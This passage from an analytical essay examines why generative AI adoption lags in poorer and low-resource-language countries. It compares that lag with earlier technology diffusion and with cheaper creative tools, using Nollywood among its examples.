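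After these adjustments, a gap of 2.1 percentage points remained. By this estimate, about 12.1% of people in the low-resource group would use AI if language were no obstacle, instead of 10.0%. That difference is about 20% of the group's current adoption, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38%. Language would then explain less than a fifth of the raw 11.4-point gap.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Three other statistical methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, but two of their intervals just included zero. Weighting also reduced the comparison group's effective size to only about 21 countries. In addition, countries are classified roughly. Nigeria counts as high-resource, presumably because its official language is English, although many Nigerians mainly speak another language. Indonesia counts as low-resource, although the paper lists Indonesian in the middle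 group of languages.

The shared regional estimates in Microsoft's data may also hide some of the effect of language. Nigeria and Ghana are on opposite sides of the study's language divide but have identical adoption rates in Microsoft's 2025 table, and so do Angola and Malawi. If the study used the same figures, these pairs cannot show any effect of language. Errors like these would usually make the estimated gap too small, and Misra and colleagues report that other ways of sorting the countries gave similar or larger gaps. I would therefore treat 20% as a rough estimate that could well be too low.

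### Japan and the rest of Asia

Japan makes it easier to separate language from the other barriers, because it is rich and well connected to the internet. Microsoft tracks how well AI models perform in Japanese using MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 50% of the questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English. In August 2024, GPT-4o scored 80% in Japanese and 89% in English. A year later, on a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

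AI use in Japan rose from 16.7% in the first half of 2025 to 22.5% in the first quarter of 2026, a figure IT之家 also gives. The most recent increase was 3.4 percentage points. Microsoft says this was more than three times as fast as the global average, but global use rose by 1.5 points, so Japan's increase was 2.3 times as large.

The timing only partly supports the language explanation. Most of the gap between the models' performance in Japanese and English had closed by August 2024, but AI use was still low in the first half of 2025. People may have needed time to notice the improvement. But the newer models were also better in general, and Microsoft mentions a wider choice of AI products and new government policies. In South Korea, the Ghibli craze also makes it hard to isolate the effect of language, although the models' gains in Korean were large. On questions from the Korean university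 entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100.

Twelve of the fifteen economies with the fastest relative growth in AI use between early 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia. Five of the twelve (Mongolia, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Cambodia) belong to the low-resource group in the study by Misra and colleagues. AI use in Laos grew by 31%, even though Microsoft names Laos, like Malawi, as a country where language holds back adoption. Models may have improved in Lao too, but the test Microsoft cites for progress across languages covers only 14 languages, which don't include Lao, Khmer or Mongolian. Relative growth also looks more impressive from a low starting point, such as Cambodia's.

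Japan's experience may not apply to Malawi, because developers had plenty of Japanese text to train models on. Misra and colleagues argue that only good new training data can solve the problem for low-resource languages.

A creator whose language the tools handle poorly can still make pictures and silent video by writing her requests in English or having a chatbot translate them. Dialogue is harder, because if no AI voice speaks Luganda well, a Ugandan director has to hire actors. That costs more, but it also gives Luganda-speaking actors some protection from being replaced.

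### Skills and training

UNESCO's report says that 67% of people in developed countries have essential digital skills, compared with 28% in developing ones. The figures come from the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and cover basic computer and Internet skills in whole populations from 2020 to 2023, so they show little about who can use generative AI. Press coverage of the report often repeats them. Karim, in *Generative AI Could Deepen Inequality, Revenue Losses in Creative Industries*, for example, gives them in a passage on the difficulties of artists in the Global South, although they aren't specific to artists.

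The 28% may also be imprecise. UNESCO gives a global mean of 53%, which is closer to the figure for developed countries even though most people live in developing ones. The averages therefore seem to count each country equally, and most countries with data must be developed. Microsoft's figure of 48.2% for the Global South is also based on ITU data but uses different definitions of the skills and the group of countries. Both sources show the South well behind, though the size of the gap differs.

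Among the developing countries that reported to UNESCO, the share with measures to build artists' digital skills rose from 67% in 2017–2020 to 81% in 2021–2024. In developed countries it rose from 77% to 93%. But a country with one workshop can count the same as a country with a national programme, and some programmes are very small. For example, between 2022 and 2024, an initiative by Culture and Development East Africa gave industry training to ten Tanzanian fashion brands, ten Ugandan ones and five women in animation.

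The team in Kazakhstan that made *Hell Grind* for the AI company Higgsfield did not have to find $400,000 for computing, get a bank to approve a foreign subscription or learn the tools alone. Their film suggests that a lack of talent is not the main constraint outside the richest countries, although very few studios have an AI company behind them.

### How much income could artists lose?

Creators who lose income will find all of these costs harder to pay. *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (UN News, 2026) reports that generative AI could cause significant losses by 2028. The projected losses are 24% for music creators and 21% for audiovisual creators, such as screenwriters and directors. These figures come from a 2024 study for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, and not from UNESCO's own calculations, according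 to Jordi Baltà Portolés, principal editor of the UNESCO report, in Creatives Unite's *We Need A Stronger Recognition Of Culture In International Frameworks*.

PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) divided creators' income into segments, such as streaming or background music, and forecast what each would be worth in 2028 without generative AI. It then estimated the share of each segment that AI output would replace. For music, it counted only tracks made entirely by AI. For film and television, it also counted the money creators would lose as AI made scripts, translation and dubbing cheaper.

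The loss is therefore measured against expected income without AI, not against today's income. If music income would otherwise have grown by 5% a year from 2023, it would have been about 28% higher by 2028. A 24% loss from that level would leave it roughly 3% below where it started. That would still hurt, but a songwriter told that AI would cost her a quarter of her income might expect a much larger drop.

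The replacement rates are also largely a matter of judgement. PMP Strategy based them on market data, about 50 interviews and workshops with CISAC's members and industry experts, and checked its assumptions with CISAC. The people consulted know the business well, but many have an interest in strong copyright rules. The summary of CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) opens with a call for policymakers to protect creators' rights.

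The projection is least informative about poor countries. The music figure covers only royalties that collecting societies gather, so it leaves out a musician who lives on cash fees from weddings. UNESCO found such societies for music in just over two-thirds of reporting countries, but only about 23% of developing countries have them for film, literature or visual art. The same limit applies to the claim in Net Influencer's *AI Threatens to Erase Billions in Creator Revenue* that digital services are the dominant source of income for creators worldwide. UNESCO's figure for digital services rose from 17% in 2018 to 35% in 2023, but it is a share of the royalties that CISAC's members collected, not of creators' total income.

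### Free plans, open models and public computing

India has had the largest giveaways of paid AI plans. In July 2025, the phone company Airtel began offering its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid AI search plan. That autumn, Google and the phone company Jio offered 18 months of a paid Gemini plan, which included some video generation, and OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year. People could use these plans without paying a subscription fee or making a foreign payment, but they still needed a phone and an internet connection.

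The offers seem to have had only a modest effect on how many people use AI. India is not among Microsoft's fifteen fastest-growing economies, so AI use there must have grown by less than 25% between early 2025 and early 2026. Worldwide, it grew by 18%. However, Microsoft may have missed people who took up the offers on their phones. Many others probably already used a free chatbot and got a better one. That would help an illustrator who kept reaching the daily limit on images, but it would not change the adoption rate.

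Price was one reason DeepSeek spread in Africa. Microsoft says DeepSeek and partners such as Huawei also promoted the chatbot through outreach and agreements with telecom companies. DeepSeek also released its model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run and change it. A production company can use the chatbot for scripts, budgets and grant applications at no cost, but it still has to pay for video generation.

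Governments can also subsidise computing directly. India's national AI programme offers startups and researchers more than 38,000 AI chips at about 65 rupees (under $1) an hour. A film studio would need an engineer to use them, so artists may benefit more from tools that other people build with the chips. For instance, the programme has supported Sarvam AI, which trains models in Indian languages.

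### Do free offers create dependence?

Critics worry that companies give tools away to gain users and collect data, and will raise prices once people rely on them. Viviana Rangel, a Colombian expert quoted by Karim, says of AI more broadly, "Our region doesn't produce this kind of technology–it consumes it." She thinks this leaves the region's artists more exposed to unintended effects. Microsoft similarly warns that DeepSeek can extend Chinese influence, though Microsoft also sells competing products.

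One reply is that many of these users would otherwise have no paid tool at all, and most of what they learn would be useful with another model. Competition also limits what a company can charge later. Three developers made large offers in India within a few months, so a customer who dislikes the price when her free year ends can try another. Leaving is harder for a studio that has built a series around characters that only one closed model draws consistently. An open-weight model is safer because its developer cannot take back downloaded copies, but a studio without suitable hardware still depends on whoever runs the model for it.

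UNESCO reports that Colombia's 40% cash rebate and 35% tax credit for film production helped attract Netflix and Amazon, and that these incentives brought more than $499 million in investment and thousands of jobs. Local crews gained skills that they can take to other productions. But UNESCO warns that relying on global platforms can push independent producers aside.

The Ugandan filmmakers have already had to manage without a large partner. MTN no longer appeared to support Kibanda Xpress when UNESCO wrote its report. In 2025, Pearlwood launched Stream East, a platform for East African films, as part of a project with money from a UNESCO fund.

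## How quickly did earlier technologies spread, and did the gaps close?

Poorer countries faced similar barriers with earlier technologies, from railways to mobile phones. Two centuries of data show that new technologies now reach these countries much sooner than they used to. But poorer countries still use them less once they arrive, and this gap tends to be wider for newer technologies.

Both findings come from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017). Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mule spindle, a cotton-spinning machine invented in 1779, to the internet, which they date to 1983. Their data measure how much a country uses a technology, for example how many computers it has or how much steel it makes in electric furnaces.

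### How to measure the lag and the intensity

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated the adoption lag, or how late a technology arrived, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On a logarithmic scale, a graph of telephone lines relative to GDP has nearly the same shape in every country. The curve lies further to the right if telephones arrived later, and lower if the country has fewer of them for its income. Comin and Hobijn used the horizontal shift to estimate the adoption lag. Comin and Mestieri extended the method by also using the vertical shift to estimate the intensity of use.

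In simplified form, the curve is:

ln(use / GDP) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *k* × ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *t* is the year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the country's adoption lag, so *t* − *τ* − *D* is the number of years since the technology arrived. For each technology, *b* and *k* are the same everywhere, and Comin and Mestieri estimate them from the long records of the United States, Britain and France. They then estimate *a* and *D* for every country. (The full equation also adjusts for income per person and for trends that affect all technologies in a group of countries.)

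The lag *D* affects how fast the curve flattens. Suppose *b* is 0 and *k* is 1, so that use relative to GDP is proportional to the years since arrival. This ratio then grows by 20% between the fifth year and the sixth, but by only 2% between the 50th and the 51st. The growth rate therefore indicates how long a country has had telephones, even if nobody recorded when the first one arrived.

After many decades, a few years' difference in arrival hardly matters and the curves run parallel. The remaining vertical gap between them comes from *a*, which Comin and Mestieri convert into an intensity of use relative to the average of 17 rich "Western" countries, including Japan. This intensity reflects anything that makes people use a technology less than their income would suggest, such as bad roads in the case of cars, or a lack of credit.

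Comin and Mestieri's data also reflect how much each user uses the technology, which can keep growing, so these curves are not S-shaped like the ones in the earlier example.

An intensity of 47% means that the technology is about half as productive in that country as in the West, not that it has 47% as many users. In the model, people respond to lower productivity by switching to other technologies, so a 1% lower intensity reduces what a country produces with the technology by about 4.6%. The gap in use can therefore be much larger than the gap in intensity.

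### What two centuries of data show

The table gives the average results for nine of the 25 technologies and for all of them together.

| Technology | Invention date | Countries with usable estimates | Average adoption lag | Average intensity (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 23 | 130 years | 83% |
| Railways (passengers) | 1825 | 36 | 73 years | 63% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 54 | 49 years | 34% |
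| Electricity | 1882 | 75 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 61 | 36 years | 27% |
| Air travel (passengers) | 1903 | 40 | 26 years | 61% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 62 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 42 | 6 years | 47% |
| All 25 technologies | | | 42 years | 47% |

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell both in the West and elsewhere, but it fell faster outside the West. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was 0.76% shorter in Western countries and 1.06% shorter in others. The fitted trend gives a lag of 37 years in the West and 79 years elsewhere for a technology invented in 1820, and about 11 and 14 years for one invented in 1983. The difference between the two groups therefore shrank from 42 years to about three.

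Intensity moved the other way. For each year later that a technology was invented, its intensity outside the West was 0.5% lower relative to the Western level. The trend falls from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to 24% for one invented in 1983.

The overall average of 47% includes the Western countries in the sample, which average 100% by definition and supply about a quarter of the estimates. The average for the other countries alone is about 36%. The internet figure has the same problem. If all 17 Western countries are among the 42 in its sample, the average for the rest is only about 28%.

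The internet reached the average country in the sample by about 1989, six years after its invention. But it was only about half as productive there as in the West, even after allowing for the country's income and its later start.

Comin and Mestieri argue that such gaps explain much of the difference in wealth between countries. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000. In their simulation, the estimated adoption lags and intensities of use produce about three quarters of that widening. If intensity of use had stayed at its early level, the West's relative income in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. Late arrival also matters in the simulation, but mainly in the nineteenth century.

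Some countries did catch up. Comin and Hobijn found that the rapid growth of Japan from the late nineteenth century, and of the "East Asian Tigers" (such as South Korea) after 1950, coincided with large cuts in their adoption lags. In a 2008 draft of the same paper, differences between technologies explain 54% of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explain only 18%.

Nobody has a good explanation for the falling intensity. Comin and Mestieri found that newer technologies do not need more capital. Geography has not changed, and the quality of institutions, another obvious candidate, has become more similar across countries. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to say whether to expect the same trend with AI.

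### How reliable are the estimates?

The method depends on *k* being the same in every country. When Comin and Mestieri let it vary, they could not reject the shared value in 94% of cases, and the new lags were very similar to the old ones. But they had to discard about a third of their estimates, mostly because the data did not cover the early, curved part of the graph. Even the estimates they kept can be rough. For a tenth of the countries, the estimated arrival date of the telegraph is at least a year before its invention.

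The downward trend in intensity held in every alternative calculation in the paper, at rates between 0.37% and 0.89% a year. But it explains only 11% of the variation, and the averages in the table do not fall steadily, since they are lowest for cars and higher for computers, mobile phones and the internet. Each average covers a different set of countries, so this doesn't prove that intensity has recovered since the car, but it is a reason not to extend the trend to AI.

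The estimates for phones and the internet are the weakest, because the data stop in the early 2000s. According to the World Bank, internet use worldwide rose from 16% to over 70% in the two decades that followed. Comin and Mestieri also assume that a country's intensity for a given technology never changes, so they had to estimate its permanent level for the internet from a few early years of data. As the earlier example of two S-curves showed, early data can make a delay look like a permanent gap.

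*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports more hopeful results. Differences in how much countries used the same technology shrank by about 4% a year on average, a rate that would halve them in about 17 years. They shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Suppose telephones reach one country 5 years after their invention and another after 20. Twenty-five years after the invention, the first country has had them four times as long as the second (20 years against 5), but 105 years after it, only 1.2 times as long. The gap due to late arrival closes by itself, which *Five Facts* would count as convergence. A gap in intensity would remain, and Comin and Mestieri find that this gap tends to be larger for newer technologies.

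### Phones and the internet since 2000

The next table compares high-income and low-income countries after Comin and Mestieri's data ended, to show whether the gaps in phones and the internet closed. The fixed broadband figure comes from ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025), and the others from ITU (2026).

| Measure | High-income countries | Low-income countries | Ratio |
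|---|---|---|---|
| Own a mobile phone (aged 10 and over) | over 95% | 57% | at least 1.7 |
| Use the internet | 93% | 32% | 2.9 |
| Mobile data per subscription per month | 20 GB | 3.4 GB | 5.9 |
| Live within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% | 21.5 |
| Fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people (2025) | 39 | 0.6 | 65 |

Phone ownership has come closest to equality. Hardly anyone in the poorest countries had a mobile phone in 2000, and now more than half of people there aged 10 and over own one. The gap between rich and poor countries is much wider for fast connections, although 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network, the older standard. This fits van Dijk's argument that the process of gaining access starts again with every innovation.

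The internet gap is still very large, with 68% of people offline in low-income countries compared with 7% in high-income ones. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) shows that internet use in the United States passed 20% in 1997 and reached 60% in 2002. Low-income countries, where 32% of people are now online, are therefore at least 24 years behind the United States. The six-year adoption lag measures only how long the internet took to reach a country, and most people there may have waited decades longer.

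It is hard to tell how fast the poorest countries are catching up, because ITU revises its estimates. A year earlier, ITU had put internet use in low-income countries at 23%. The rise to 32% would be unusually large for a single year, so much of it is probably a correction to the earlier estimate.

The gap in mobile data use between high-income and low-income countries may have started to narrow. ITU's *Growth in Internet traffic remains strong* (2024) and *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) both report that subscriptions in high-income countries used about eight times as much data as those in low-income countries. In the 2026 edition, the ratio was about six. But the difference grew from 15.7 to 16.6 gigabytes between the 2025 and 2026 editions, and revisions may account for some of the fall in the ratio.

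Mobile data figures also leave out most internet traffic, because fixed connections carry almost five times as much. Low-income countries have very few fixed connections. According to a World Bank report that covers both mobile and fixed traffic, the gap is widening. In high-income countries, median traffic per person rose from 1,200 to 1,400 gigabytes between 2022 and 2023. Connection speeds there then increased by half in a year, to 143 megabits per second, while speeds in low-income and lower-middle-income countries stagnated below 25.

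For a filmmaker, the amount of data she can use matters more than whether she counts as an internet user. The 200 minutes of video generated for the ten-minute film described earlier come to 15 gigabytes. The average mobile subscription in a high-income country uses more than that in a month, but one in a low-income country takes over four months to use as much. A filmmaker in a low-income country would probably also pay more for data relative to her income. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income per person in the median country, but 6.1% in the median least developed country.

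The gap in ownership has narrowed a great deal for phones and less for the internet, while the gap in the amount of use remains large. This is broadly what Comin and Mestieri's results would suggest. However, gigabytes are not a good measure of benefit, because someone who uses 3.4 gigabytes for messages and mobile payments may gain more than someone who uses 20 for video clips.

### Is AI spreading more evenly?

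AI has spread fast. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024, copying the wording of their main question from a 1984 government survey about computers. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, 39.6% used generative AI at work or elsewhere. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises this figure to 45%. By comparison, use was about 20% for the internet two years after 1995 and for computers three years after the IBM PC came out in 1981.

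The starting dates are debatable, since shops already sold personal computers in 1977 and the internet existed long before 1995. But earlier dates would make the older technologies' spread look even slower. Most of AI's lead over the computer comes from use outside work, which was 34% for AI, compared with 5% for computers at home in 1984. Computers were expensive, while anyone who already had a phone or computer with internet access could try ChatGPT for free.

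The same advantage may have made AI more evenly spread across countries than the internet was at a similar stage. When 16% of the world's people used the internet, over 60% of people in the United States did, at least 3.7 times the world average. Microsoft estimates that in the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used AI, compared with 33.0% in the United States, only 1.8 times the world average. The United States uses AI unusually little for its income, so this comparison makes AI look more evenly spread than it is. But even France's rate, 49.6%, was only 2.6 times the world average.

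But people generally need to be online to use AI, so its use in low-income countries can't rise much above 32% until more people are connected. These countries may follow the half-ceiling curve from the earlier example for a while.

Gaps within countries are easier to compare with those of the past, because some surveys have covered both AI and the internet. Watanabe compares the two at similar levels of overall use, which was possible for 16 of 35 European countries. In Austria, for example, 39.4% of people used AI in 2025 and 41.0% used the internet in 2003. The gap in AI use between Austrians with high and low levels of education was 26 percentage points (54.1% compared with 28.0%), while the gap in internet use in 2003 was 57 points.

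The gap was smaller for AI than for the internet in 15 of the 16 countries, with a median of 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. Measured as a ratio, the median gap was also smaller for AI, at 2.8 compared with 3.9. This result is weaker because three countries had a larger ratio for AI, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Watanabe removed five countries that he had matched to their first year of internet data.

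The finding has other weaknesses. Watanabe did not publicly register his analysis plan, had already seen some of the figures, and expected the AI gap to be smaller. The result also leaves out early internet adopters such as Germany, France and Sweden, so it doesn't apply to Europe as a whole.

The rise in Europe's education levels is a more serious problem. Suppose 80% of highly educated people and 30% of everyone else use a technology. If 20% of the population is highly educated, overall use is 40%. If 35% is, as might be the case two decades later, overall use is 47.5% at the same two rates. A fair comparison for 40% AI use would therefore be an earlier internet year, when the gap between the groups may have been smaller. When Watanabe accounted for education levels, the AI gap was only about 10 or 11 points smaller than the internet gap, instead of 27.6, and he could match only seven or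 eight countries.

Pupils might also distort the comparison, because the survey counts a 17-year-old still at school as having low education. In Czechia, 47.2% of the low-education group used AI, more than the national average of 35.4%. But students also used the internet heavily in the earlier years. Among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are students, the AI gap was still 21.7 points smaller than the earlier internet gap, and it was smaller in all 12 countries Watanabe could compare. I therefore accept that the gap in percentage points is smaller for AI in these countries, but not that it is half as large.

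Bick and colleagues, by contrast, found almost the same pattern by education for AI as for the personal computer. In 2024, 36% of American workers whose highest degree was a bachelor's used generative AI for their job, compared with 18% of those without a degree. In 1984, the corresponding figures for using a computer at work were 43% and 20%. They matched the two technologies by time since launch rather than by level of use, but that makes little difference because the overall rates were also close (26.5% for AI and 25% for computers).

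Both findings could be right, because they concern different technologies and different people. Bick and colleagues studied use at work. AI and computers are both most useful there in office jobs, which tend to go to people with degrees. Watanabe's figures also cover students, retired people and anyone who uses AI only at home. A free chatbot is much easier to start using than a home internet connection was in 2003.

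The measured gap also depends on how each study groups people. Bick and colleagues put everyone without a bachelor's degree in one group, while Watanabe compares the highest education level with the lowest and leaves out the middle. Across the EU in 2025, 49.0% of people with high education used generative AI, compared with 25.7% of those with medium education and 22.3% of those with low education. The main divide was between people with high education and everyone else, and the ratio between the top two groups, 1.9, is close to the American ratio.

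The gap at work is more relevant to people who make a living from art. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. On average, 12% used generative AI for their job, with national rates from under 3% to about 25%. People whose jobs included more tasks that AI could help with were more likely to use it. This link was stronger among those with a university education and in countries where more people already used computers regularly at work, so gaps in computer use may be slowing the spread of generative AI.

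## Did cheaper cameras, software and recording tools narrow the gap in the arts?

The price of artists' tools has fallen sharply several times before. On the Arts' *Generative AI and the Falling Costs of Art Creation* presents generative AI as the next step after cheap paper, photography and phones that can shoot a feature film. The comparison works well for making art, but cheaper tools have done less to help artists reach an audience and get paid.

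### What the tools cost

Before 2000, a camera for shooting cinema films cost about $250,000 (Waldfogel, 2015, *Cinematic Explosion*). Digital cinema cameras began to appear after 2000, and by 2008 a camera that shot professional-quality video cost $2,000. Independent filmmakers therefore waited about eight years for an affordable digital camera.

The old price exaggerates the barrier somewhat, because even Hollywood studios usually rented their cameras. But directors who shot on film also paid for film stock and processing with every take, and digital cameras removed that charge. (AI video brings a similar charge back.)

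| Tool | Price for professionals | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema camera | About $250,000 before 2000 | $2,000 in 2008 |
| Colour correction (DaVinci Resolve) | At least $200,000 until 2009 | $995 in 2010, with a free basic version in 2011 |
| Music software | $6,000 for the four-track Pro Tools in 1991 | GarageBand, free with a new Mac in 2004 |

Film studios had used earlier da Vinci colour systems since the 1980s, so independent filmmakers waited more than 20 years for access and then got the software almost at once.

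Blender, a program for 3D animation and effects, has been free and open-source since 2002. *Flow*, a Latvian feature made with it, won the Oscar for best animated film in 2025. The version of Blender available in 2002 was far less capable than the one used to make *Flow*. The film also cost about €3.5 million, even though the software was free.

The budgets reported for the cheapest films leave out much of their real cost, as do those for some AI films. Ed Burns made the feature *Newlyweds* (2011) for $9,000 with a Canon camera and three lenses. That almost certainly didn't cover normal wages, and Burns was already a well-known actor and director, which must have helped him find an audience.

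*How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age* (Waldfogel, 2017) cites an industry estimate that a record label traditionally spent about $1 million to launch a new artist's album. By 2017, a musician could record a passable song on a computer and put it on iTunes for about $10, although that amount, unlike the $1 million, did not cover promotion.

Cheaper cameras were available to museums too. In 2003, Canon sold a digital camera with interchangeable lenses for $899. The Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam put images of 125,000 works online in 2012, and the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York released about 375,000 images for free use in 2017. But more than 20 years after the Canon camera came out, many small museums still have a backlog of works to digitize, mainly because they lack staff.

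### More works, and more hits from outsiders

Joel Waldfogel, an economist at the University of Minnesota, studied what happened when digital technology made creative works cheaper to produce and distribute. He counted new works in four industries and measured how many of the successful ones came from outside the companies that traditionally decided what reached the public. The table gives the results from his 2017 paper.

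| Industry | New works in the United States | Outsiders' share of successful works |
|---|---|---|
| Music | About three times as many recordings in 2010 as in 2000 | Independent labels had 12% of top-selling albums in 2000 and 35% in 2010 |
| Film | About 500 features in 1990 and nearly 3,000 in 2010 | Independents had 20% of revenue in 2000 and about 40% in 2012 |
| Books | 85,000 self-published titles in 2008 and almost 400,000 in 2012 | Self-published books had none of the bestsellers in 2007 and over 10% in 2014 |
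| Television | 100 new series in 2000 and later more than 250 | Shows from outside the main networks and HBO were under 10% of the top-rated in 1970 and about 75% in 2010 |

The film count comes from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), so it could have grown because the database became more complete. Waldfogel therefore also checked submissions to the Sundance Film Festival, which charges an entry fee. They rose by 57% between 2004 and 2008, so at least some of the growth was real.

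The film study counts a film as independent if none of eight named studios produced it, so an "independent" film can be a large production. *The Hunger Games* (2012) counts because its studio, Lionsgate, is not one of the eight. Independents already had 25% to 30% of box-office revenue in the early 1990s, which makes the later rise to 40% less dramatic. The television figure includes cable channels owned by large media companies, such as Fox's FX. The figure for books is the best evidence about individuals because it covers self-published authors.

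As a rough measure of quality, Waldfogel counted films that scored at least 87 out of 100 on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that combines critics' reviews. There were about 35 a year from 1993 to 1999 and about 80 a year after 2003. Total production probably grew faster than that, so the share of films that won acclaim probably fell, even though audiences had more good films to choose from.

Some of the increase may also reflect a growing number of critics. Waldfogel found that films ranked between about 800th and 1,000th in popularity had no listed reviews in the early 1990s, but about 60% of films in that range had them after 2005. A good but obscure film from 1993 may be missing from his count because nobody reviewed it.

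He therefore also looked at which films American television channels showed from 2009 to 2013. Channels show fewer old films, so he separated the effect of a film's age from the effect of its release year:

ln(share of airings) = age effect + release-year effect

The release-year effect was about 1 higher for films from 2000 than for films from 1990, which means that, after adjusting for age, channels showed the films of 2000 about 2.7 times as much (*e* to the power of 1). This measure doesn't depend on critics, but a year with more films can score higher even if its films are no better. The release-year effect also fell after 2006, while production kept rising.

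### Why it helps to let more people try

Waldfogel's main argument is that cheap entry matters because nobody can reliably predict which works will succeed. Suppose it costs $50,000 to publish a book, so a publisher rejects every manuscript that it expects to earn less. If the cost falls to $5,000, more manuscripts become worth publishing. With perfect forecasts, each additional book would earn between $5,000 and $50,000, and readers would gain little. But a real forecast is the book's true earnings plus an error:

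forecast = true earnings + error

When a publisher's sales predictions are far off, some of the books it would once have rejected turn out to be bestsellers. Prediction errors are common, since only about 5% to 10% of new creative works earn back their costs.

In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel used information available before release to predict how well music recordings would sell. The two-thirds predicted to sell least sold about 20 times as much as the two-thirds that actually sold least. Listeners therefore gained far more from the additional music than they would have if labels had always known which recordings would fail.

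The effect is weaker for film. Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, estimates the corresponding ratio at about 13 for television, 9 for books and 4 for films. Information such as genre, budget and cast explained 57% of the variation in films' success, compared with 22% for books and 11% for television. Part of the reason may be that large budgets help films succeed, since they pay for stars and usually come with large advertising campaigns.

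Waldfogel assumed that about 250 of the American films of 2016 would have been released even without digital technology, and that these were the ones with the best prospects. The rest attracted only about 10% of the audience, measured by the number of IMDb ratings. If there were 3,000 films, as in 2010, the 250 would have averaged about 100 times the audience per film of the rest.

His calculations measure what audiences gain, and cheaper production does not always benefit audiences as much. Monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025 as language models spread, but Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) estimate in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that AI books benefited readers only modestly.

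### Nollywood

Nigeria's film industry, known as Nollywood, became popular well before the $2,000 cinema camera was available. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) traces its popularity to the early 1990s, when camcorders replaced 35-millimetre film cameras. According to WIPO (2007), the UN's intellectual property agency, producers sold their films directly to the public on video for two or three dollars each. UNESCO counted 872 video features made in Nigeria in 2006, compared with 485 major films made in the United States.

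Nigerian producers built an industry without equipment as good as Hollywood's. The Conversation's *From Nollywood to New Nollywood* mentions the films' bad lighting, bad sound and amateur editing. But people watched them at home or in small video parlours, where a camcorder picture was probably good enough. IMF (2016) quotes the writer Patrick Ebewo, who attributes the films' popularity to their low cost and local subjects.

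Margins were thin, though. According to How We Made It In Africa's *Nigeria's film industry*, a film cost $25,000 to $70,000 on average, most sold more than 20,000 copies, and the biggest hits sold over 200,000. At $2 a copy, 200,000 copies bring in $400,000, but 20,000 bring in only $40,000 before sellers take their share, which is not enough to cover the more expensive films. Even the most popular actors usually earned $1,000 to $3,000 per film, though Omotola Jalade Ekeinde, one of the highest-paid, earned $32,000.

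Nigerian film producers had cheap cameras but still lacked cinemas and finance. In the early 2000s, Filmmaker Magazine reported that Nigeria had no cinemas because churches had taken over the old buildings, and that filmmakers got no money from the government or television. Producers therefore depended on selling discs, which were easy to pirate.

The Conversation's *The who and how of pirates threatening the Nollywood film industry* puts Nollywood's losses from piracy at $2 billion a year. That seems too high, at least for discs. At $2 each, it would mean a billion lost sales, or more than five for every Nigerian. But piracy could ruin a producer even before cheap video. According to TheCable's *Nigerian filmmakers, pay-TV sector in chokehold of digital piracy*, someone stole the master copy of Moses Olaiya's 1982 comedy *Orun Mooru* while it was in cinemas, and several cinemas reportedly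 showed it without paying him.

Distribution is still a problem. Arbiterz reports that Netflix and Amazon have cut their spending on Nigerian films just as production has become cheaper. An actress can now shoot a film in three days in a rented apartment and put it on YouTube, which pays her according to views and lets her keep the rights. But The Nollywood Reporter's *Sizing Up Africa's Film Market* warns that advertising income is unreliable and describes YouTube as a means of survival rather than expansion.

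In a 2017 interview with the American Economic Association, Waldfogel worried that the apparent golden age might be partly due to a temporary contest between Netflix and Amazon, which were spending heavily on content to become the leading platform.

### When small cinemas had to pay

Digital projection saved distributors money, but cinemas had to buy the equipment. According to *Estimating the Costs of Standardization* (Caoui, 2022), a film print cost $1,500 to $2,500, while a hard drive that could hold a film cost $50, plus a few hundred dollars for encryption and transport. Distributors saved more than $1 billion a year. Cinemas paid up to $100,000 per screen, according to *Pandora's digital box* (Bordwell, 2013). Digital projectors let cinemas do without skilled projectionists, but a family that ran its own projector at weekends saved little that way.

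A fixed cost is harder on a small cinema because it sells fewer tickets. A $100,000 projector that lasts ten years costs about 19 cents per ticket for a screen that sells 1,000 tickets a week, but 96 cents for one that sells 200. Thomas Epps, who owned a drive-in in Tennessee, said in The Independent's *Drive-in theaters facing oblivion without funds to go digital* that converting to digital was "not going to bring in another dollar".

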